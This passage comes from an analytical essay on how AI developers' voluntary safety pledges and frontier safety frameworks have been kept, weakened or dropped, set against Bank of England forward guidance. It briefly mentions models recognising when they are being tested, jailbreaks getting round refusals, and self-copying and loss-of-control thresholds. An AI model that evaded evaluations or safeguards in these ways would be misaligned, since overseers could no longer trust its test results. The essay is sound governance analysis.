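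The promise didn't require much sacrifice, however. At the December, January and March meetings, the committee voted unanimously to leave the rate unchanged. Economists had proposed a more demanding promise, in which a central bank commits to keeping rates low for longer than it otherwise would and accepts higher inflation later. That promise is time-inconsistent, because the bank will want to raise rates once the economy recovers. The Bank of England discussed it only as a theoretical possibility, in a footnote. Its own guidance was mainly meant to explain how it already intended to behave, so the case is weak evidence that an institution will keep a promise it has come to regret.

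Critics were more concerned about what replaced the threshold. The Bank had kept its promise about the first threshold, but it did not try to set another. Buckley argued in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking* that the Bank had given up a "conditional pre-commitment" and gone back to judging each piece of economic news as it came in. Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts warned the policy had become confusing.

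### The Federal Reserve's version

The US Federal Reserve had adopted a similar threshold eight months before the Bank of England. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. The threshold replaced earlier guidance that gave a date, mid-2015. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, chairman Ben Bernanke said that both versions implied a first rise in 2015.

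Unemployment fell faster than expected in the United States too. In December 2013 the Fed added that it would probably hold its rate down until "well past" the threshold, and in March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it dropped the number. The Federal Reserve (2014) said that its policy intentions had not changed. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, said that people now wanted to know what would happen after 6.5 percent, and that the committee had never considered unemployment a "sufficient statistic" for the labour market.

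The Fed withdrew its threshold shortly before unemployment reached it, while the Bank of England published new guidance early but kept the old threshold in force until unemployment had passed it. The Bank's approach makes it easier to check whether a promise was kept, because the original text applies until the threshold is passed. But both central banks were telling people to expect low rates for longer than the threshold required, so neither was using the revision to escape a burden. An AI developer that revises a threshold as its model approaches it will usually be reducing its own burden, so it deserves more suspicion.

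### Whether people believed it

The Bank of England reported three surveys of the guidance's effects, all taken before the February revision. About 75 percent of firms in one business survey and 90 percent in another could pick out the guidance from a list, but only about a fifth of households could. Nearly half the firms in each survey said the guidance had led them to expect low rates for longer, as did 23 percent of households. Most firms also said they felt more confident about the economy. About as many households felt less confident as felt more confident, perhaps because savers disliked the prospect of low returns. Most households, 79 percent, planned to do nothing differently.

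These figures probably overstate the guidance's effect. The business surveys were voluntary, and one asked about the Bank's "recent policies and communications" in general, which could have included other schemes. The figures also rely on people's own accounts of why their expectations changed.

The response in financial markets was less encouraging. Short-term market rates rose after the announcement, partly because the economic news was good. But the guidance may also have helped push them up, since the Bank of England acknowledged that some investors had expected a threshold below 7 percent and less emphasis on the risks. Investors told the Bank that rates would have been even higher without the guidance, but this is hard to verify.

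Economists seem to have understood that 7 percent was not a trigger. Between the November and February reports, those polled by Reuters moved their forecast of when unemployment would reach the threshold about 18 months earlier, but moved their forecast of the first rate rise only six months earlier. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) noted little reaction in financial markets when the old guidance lapsed. That suggests the change did not greatly damage the Bank's credibility with investors, though it doesn't show whether households trusted the next announcement less.

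Earlier research on other central banks, which the Bank of England reviewed in 2013, found that people often only partly believe such promises. In April 2009 the Bank of Canada conditionally committed to hold its rate at 0.25 percent until the second quarter of 2010. The economist Michael Woodford found that market rates fell at once, but those for ten to twelve months ahead stayed above 0.25 percent. Investors evidently thought the bank might raise its rate early.

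People may also treat a promise as a forecast. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Fed's vaguer guidance pointed to higher rates than people had expected, forecasters predicted lower unemployment. They seemed to take the guidance as information about the Fed's view of the economy, rather than as a sign that the Fed had become stricter. By contrast, Raskin found that the Fed's first date-based statement, in August 2011, changed investors' views of how it set policy. A revised date in January 2012 had no significant effect of this kind.

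### What carries over to AI thresholds

The Bank had a large staff, decades of data and fresh figures every month, but its central forecast of when unemployment would reach the threshold was still wrong by about two and a half years. It had even identified productivity as the likely source of error. AI developers have much less experience forecasting when a model will acquire a given capability, so they should expect to be surprised at least as badly.

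A surprise would also hurt AI developers more than it hurt the Bank. Reaching its threshold early released the Bank from its commitment, but a developer's commitment begins when it reaches a capability threshold. If that happens early, the developer may have to delay a model because it planned to finish the safeguards two years later. The buffer that Karnofsky proposed helps only if it is longer than the forecasting error.

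The Bank's problem with its proxy can also arise with AI thresholds. The unemployment figures were accurate but had become a poor guide to slack. Question-and-answer tests for biological weapons can mislead in the same way, so a developer may be right that its model has crossed the threshold without becoming dangerous. The Bank could make a similar argument persuasively because public data on inflation and pay supported it. A developer should have to produce evidence of comparable quality, preferably from tests run by somebody else.

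That is harder for a developer that tests its own models, whereas the Bank's unemployment figures came from the Office for National Statistics. The Bank also had a legal mandate under the Bank of England Act 1998 to set interest rates to meet an inflation target chosen by the government. That target still applied after the unemployment threshold had gone, so people could still predict roughly what the Bank would do. If a developer drops a voluntary threshold, there may be no other rule to fall back on.

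Finally, the Bank had no competitors. The Federal Reserve could not take the Bank's customers while the Bank waited for unemployment to fall, so other central banks' actions did not affect how hard the promise was to keep.

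## Early pledges by OpenAI and Google

In one of the first pledges by an AI developer, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organisation, said in 2018 that it would stop competing to build human-level AI if a careful rival was close to building it first. Google promised that year not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Both companies made these pledges before either had published a capability threshold.

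### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI planned to try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. Because it worried that late-stage development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

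Under escape clauses like Karnofsky's, a rival's progress is a reason to carry on, while under the Charter it is a reason to stop. The two are compatible in principle, since escape clauses are meant for reckless rivals and the Charter's promise for careful ones. But OpenAI decides which kind of rival it faces, and it loses far less by concluding that the rival is reckless.

The promise is hard to trigger because almost every term in it requires judgement, and OpenAI did not say who would make that judgement. The Charter contains no test of whether a project is "value-aligned". Estimating a rival's chance of building AGI within two years means forecasting the progress of somebody else's private research, which is probably harder than forecasting unemployment, as the Bank of England does.

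The rival must also come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. If two companies are equally close, or if each believes it is ahead, neither has to stop competing. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI says it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The better it does this, the less likely it is to have to help a rival. If a rival did qualify, the two companies would still have to agree on what help OpenAI would give.

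The promise has also become far more expensive to keep. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, academics and advocacy groups, put the donations OpenAI had raised as a nonprofit at $130.5 million. By April 2026, OpenAI's valuation was on a par with Anthropic's, at $800 billion (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Assisting a rival could mean giving it chips, staff and intellectual property. OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping the promise, whereas the developer in the earlier worked example lost only some customers during a delay. It is hard to imagine that breaking the promise would damage OpenAI's reputation enough to cost it as much.

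### Whether the clause still stands

For several years OpenAI presented the clause as evidence that its incentives were sound. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it said that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) lists the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

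In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring without saying whether the new for-profit corporation would adopt the Charter. The following April, the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to preserve the clause. The signatories also asked whether OpenAI considered other leading AI companies not to be aligned with its mission, and if so, why. Without an answer, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any existing rival could qualify for its help.

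The attorneys general secured a commitment to the Charter's principles. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the new corporation would use them to carry out its mission. However, Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), pointed out that the clause would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The attorneys general can enforce their own conditions, so OpenAI would probably risk a lawsuit if it abandoned the Charter outright. It would risk much less by never finding that a rival had met the Charter's conditions.

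Delaware also required the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI put the stop-and-assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety", so one could reasonably argue that this rule covers a decision to stop and assist. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

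In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Our principles*, a new statement that left out the clause but did not withdraw it. The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in September, so Desmarais overstated the change in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman (2026) offered something much weaker than the clause. He expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger this collaboration, and a company can collaborate with a rival while still competing with it. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the clause.

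The 2025 open letter came close to arguing that the clause already applied. OpenAI had told the US government that American AI needed to prevail over China's. The signatories replied that if an American company had to reach AGI first, OpenAI might do better to help an American rival than to compete with it. They did not claim that any particular company had met the clause's conditions.

Since then, OpenAI has forecast that AGI will arrive well within two years. Not For Private Gain's 2026 update cites an interview in which Altman said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. But the clause doesn't require OpenAI to help anyone if it expects to build AGI first. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stands by the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

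### Google's weapons and surveillance pledge

Google's 2018 pledge prohibited some uses of AI outright, listing them under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also covered technologies "that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025).

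Google judged for itself whether the pledge prohibited each new product or contract it considered, and the wording left some room for interpretation. Software that sorts drone footage can help an army choose targets, for example, but a company could say that its principal purpose is to analyse images. Governments also disagree about which norms of surveillance are internationally accepted. But building an autonomous missile would almost certainly have broken the pledge.

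Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. In the new text, quoted in the Jersey Evening Post (2025), the company promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old list named things that Google would not make, whereas the new text describes how Google will supervise its work and leaves it free to take on almost any project it thinks it can supervise properly.

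Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defended the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved since 2018. They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The post did not mention the promises Google had dropped, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post.

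The argument about democracies supports a narrower change than the one Google made. To help democratic governments defend themselves, Google could have added an exception for that work and kept the rest of the list. That goal doesn't explain why it also dropped the promise about surveillance. Competition is a more plausible explanation, because a company that refuses military work loses more when its rivals are willing to do it. The pledge had no escape clause, so Google could not relax it without rewriting it. Tocqueville's worry about constitutions that are too hard to change applies here, because Google might have kept a looser list instead of discarding the whole thing.

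Fortune's commentary criticized Google's manner, recalling the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", and accusing it of showing its "guile". AFP pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that the administration asked for the change.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means capacity on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The promise was unconditional, so OpenAI could have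 started keeping it at once.

The promise was potentially valuable. Spending on safety is some evidence that a developer is serious, and it can make other promises easier to keep, but a promise to spend has neither effect until the developer pays.

The wording of the pledge was also inexact. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI could have left 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points until the year beginning in July 2026, and nobody could have proved a breach before then. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more chips.

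Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. The company reassessed the team's much smaller budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published a paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman then returned, and another said it had existed from the start.

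All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't confirm the figure. Together, these accounts are strong evidence that OpenAI did not provide 20 percent a year, but they leave open whether the team received 5 percent. OpenAI might have intended to provide most of the computing power later, but its decision to disband the team in the first year makes that less plausible.

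OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike's posts. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that favored testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. That preference may explain why OpenAI lost interest in the team's research, but not what happened to the 20 percent.

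OpenAI had also required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. They could lose vested shares if they refused or broke it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such agreements were in force, they made outsiders less likely to learn of a broken promise, which reduced the penalty OpenAI could expect for breaking one.

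### Comparing the three

| Promise | When it applied | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop and assist | When a careful rival came close to AGI first | OpenAI | Still in the Charter in September 2026, but untested |
| Google, 2018: no weapons or abusive surveillance | Whenever Google considered a new project | Google | Google removed it in February 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of computing power | From July 2023, over four years | OpenAI, with no agreed measure | Reportedly unmet when OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |

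The vaguest of these promises has lasted longest, probably because OpenAI has never had to act on it. A company usually has less reason to remove a promise it can always say doesn't apply than one that would block an upcoming contract. The attorneys general have since made the vague promise harder to delete, but they have done little to make OpenAI more likely to follow it.

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's pledge, even though it included a number, because they could not see how the company divided its chips. Kahn had to rely on half a dozen people who thought they were risking their jobs or shares. OpenAI could have avoided this by publishing the team's share each year and how it was calculated. By contrast, anyone with a copy of Google's old principles could see that the list had been removed, and Bloomberg's reporters worked from screenshots.

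Google at least withdrew its pledge publicly, so from February 2025 employees and customers who had relied on it knew that it no longer applied and could decide how to respond. A safety researcher who joined OpenAI because of the 20 percent promise had no such notice, and might have learned that it was not being kept only when managers refused a request for chips.

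## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

OpenAI and Google wrote their early pledges separately. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies jointly promised that each would publish a framework for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because the promise set a deadline and specified some of what the frameworks had to contain, outsiders could later check which companies had kept it.

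### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Cohere, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA.

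Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable", and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This conditional commitment covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company racing a reckless rival.

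The Seoul commitments are less strict than they look, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model stays below them. A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how the company plans to deploy it. If a company measured risk against what its rivals had already released, it could keep releasing more dangerous models without crossing its threshold, as long as its rivals did too. Companies can also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them or for publishing a framework late.

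According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU also aimed to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit.

### Who published a framework

| Position at the end of 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
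| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Not on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks | IBM, Samsung Electronics |

Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the governments announced the commitments, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs even earlier. These three had already done most of what was required, so the other companies' frameworks are better evidence that the deadline worked. Meta's first framework, Cohere's framework and xAI's draft all date from February 2025, and in March METR (2025) also linked to frameworks from G42, Magic and Naver.

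*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment of twelve frameworks by the research group SaferAI, counts all twelve companies as having kept their promise to publish. That is generous to xAI, whose final version came about six months late. xAI's earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on cybersecurity evaluations, and in August it published a final version without them. As a result, xAI never had to act on a threshold its model had already passed. xAI broke no rule, since the thresholds were only in a draft, and the timing doesn't prove that it removed them because of Grok 4's results.

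xAI also weakened other commitments in the final version. It dropped a promise to have outside specialists test its safeguards, and its February promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify" in August. However, the document's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon is the most detailed that SaferAI found in any framework.

### Google DeepMind's framework

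Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times, so readers can compare how firmly it worded the same promises at different dates.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, the company traces the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

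To get some warning before that happens, the company runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold a little below the critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level, even if it improves between rounds of testing. This is much like the buffer Karnofsky proposed. After an alert, the company draws up a response plan, which usually means better security, better safeguards against misuse, or both. Under version 3.1 it may also move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but the company itself decides how far the model is from the critical level.

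Google DeepMind's wording has changed most on what the company will do if safeguards are not ready. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a response plan "may involve" a hold. The company published that version on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and on the same day that Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. It left the sentence about a hold out of *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and has not restored it.

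The rule on releases has become firmer. Under version 2.0, a model that had reached a critical level could not go on general release until an internal body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 extended this to all external deployments, and to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. But the current text has no clear counterpart to the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all. It does require adequate security before development continues, and a company can reasonably keep developing a model that outsiders cannot yet misuse, provided nobody can steal it. However, Google DeepMind can meet that requirement by matching the security that other developers apply to similar models.

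Google DeepMind has also removed several numbers from its threshold definitions. For models that accelerate AI research, its example in 2024 was a threefold improvement in the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February 2025 it was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Since September 2025 the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as "sharpened", while SaferAI marked them down as less precise. SaferAI has the better case on this threshold, because an outsider could at least have argued about whether progress had doubled.

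Google DeepMind's framework has also come to depend more on what other developers do. The first version made no allowance for this. In the introduction to the second, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which amounts to an escape clause with no stated trigger. The company removed that warning from version 3.0 but added a comparison with rivals to its rules for accepting risk. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

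That is often true for any single release. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind can make this comparison in an internal assessment without damaging its reputation, unlike a developer that invokes METR's escape clause.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, judged the latest version an improvement overall. The company raised its recommended security for three of its critical levels and added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. The commentary was less favorable about the new governance section, which is a single paragraph. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a response plan, but the latest version refers to "the appropriate governance function".

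### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled experimental. It did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in April that the model had undergone "pre-release testing".

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that one governance expert called the six-page card "meager". It did not mention outside testers. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, records in its *Open Letter Background Information* that Google added a reference to third-party testers on 28 April without naming them. A longer report followed in June.

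In August, 63 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which government agencies and other outsiders had tested each model, and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among those checking Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

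The Seoul text gives little support to the complaint about the delay. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline. They also promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. The words "as appropriate" left the use of outside evaluators to the companies' own judgement.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the companies had promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. According to the letter, Google refused to tell journalists whether the institute had tested this one. Google could answer that it promised only a general account of its methods, not one for every model. That reading is possible, but it would leave the public unable to tell whether anyone outside the company had examined the model they were using.

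No official body had the job of deciding between these readings. The dispute brought Google some bad publicity, and the public learned that the institute had tested the model. Other companies faced similar criticism that year. Nolan reports that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company can exempt a model from them by deciding that it is not a frontier model.

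### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas, which count equally towards the overall score.

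| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
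| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, and aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their practices, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. The researchers also scored only what the frameworks contain, so the scores will be too low for companies that do more than they publish and too high for those that break their promises. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so its third place deserves some caution. The order also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

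The weaknesses shared by nearly all the frameworks are more informative than the ranking. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified, and none scored above 10 percent. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words such as "severe" without saying how likely a severe outcome would have to be. None set a proper numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

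No company scored more than 50 percent on stopping development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored 50 percent, but even their wording can be loose. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Most companies also lack anyone independent to challenge such a decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

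Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point of governance would score 75 percent in that area, where the median is 20 percent. Doing the same for risk analysis would give a score of only 39 percent. Companies already know how to set up a risk committee, because banks have had them for years, but nobody yet has a good way to calculate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

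### What a shared deadline achieved

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. Several developers released new models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

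Those developers acted before they had proof of danger, which is the purpose of a buffer. Their decisions suggest that companies will apply safeguards they have ready, but are not evidence that a company would hold back a finished model for months because its safeguards were missing. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a model could cross a threshold without its developer noticing.

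The deadline probably led several companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all. Once the documents existed, outsiders could compare versions. Without xAI's draft, nobody outside the company could have known that Grok 4 had passed a threshold xAI once considered using.

The deadline did much less for the contents. By METR's count, only eight of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain. Nor do the companies agree on what they are trying to prevent. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would pass xAI's mark but not OpenAI's.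 Whatever progress governments made on shared thresholds, these two companies were still using very different ones in 2025. (Researchers and companies have since proposed common limits, and the EU and California have attached legal duties to frameworks.)

The lack of a penalty also gave companies a reason not to publish a framework. Critics can quote, compare and score what a company publishes, but one that publishes nothing mostly avoids this. For example, Cohere published a framework and has the lowest score in SaferAI's study, while Mistral AI made the same promise but published nothing and has no score.

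## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and its clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also cut the number of risk levels from four to two and stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade people.

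### From four levels to two

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy. It rated the model before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI (2025) repeated both limits in a February update for the Paris summit, about two months before replacing them.

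The second version keeps only High and Critical because, according to OpenAI, the lower levels had no operational role in its work. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously ruled out anything above medium. This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the rating after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if safeguards lowered its rating enough.

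OpenAI made a more important change to how it judges whether safeguards are good enough. It used to rerun the same capability tests on the protected model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, pointed out that a model that refuses plain requests will do badly on such tests even if a jailbreak would get round the refusals. OpenAI now has to list the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and assess how well those work. This method is better, but it lacks the pass mark the old one had. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient.

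OpenAI also weakened two promises about testing. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but it now uses outside testers if it decides a release warrants them. It had also promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for particular kinds of misuse. It now mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. According to the online commentary, OpenAI had ignored both promises, and the new wording on audits is "weaker but more honest".

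### What High and Critical require

| Area | A model reaches High if it can | A model reaches Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
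| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would | Do research better than any human scientist, or sustain progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months |

OpenAI requires strong security for models that reach High in any of the three areas. Models that reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity also need safeguards against misuse before release. Those that reach High in cybersecurity need further safeguards, against the model itself acting harmfully, before OpenAI uses them internally on a large scale.

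A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so for cybersecurity the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The rule is almost identical in the other two areas. The rule became a practical matter in August 2026 with OpenAI's Astra model.

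The rule is not entirely clear about what would end a halt. On its own, it lets OpenAI resume once it has written a standard. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the more natural reading is that OpenAI must also meet the standard. It is also unclear how much work has to stop. The 2023 version restricted further development of "that model" and explicitly allowed work to make it safer, but the new rule includes neither detail. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which may explain why the rule is so short.

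OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds. In the 2023 version, a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowers the threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The 2023 version also rated a model critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, so OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. But the 2025 version drops that threshold and lists the ability among areas for research.

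### Who decides

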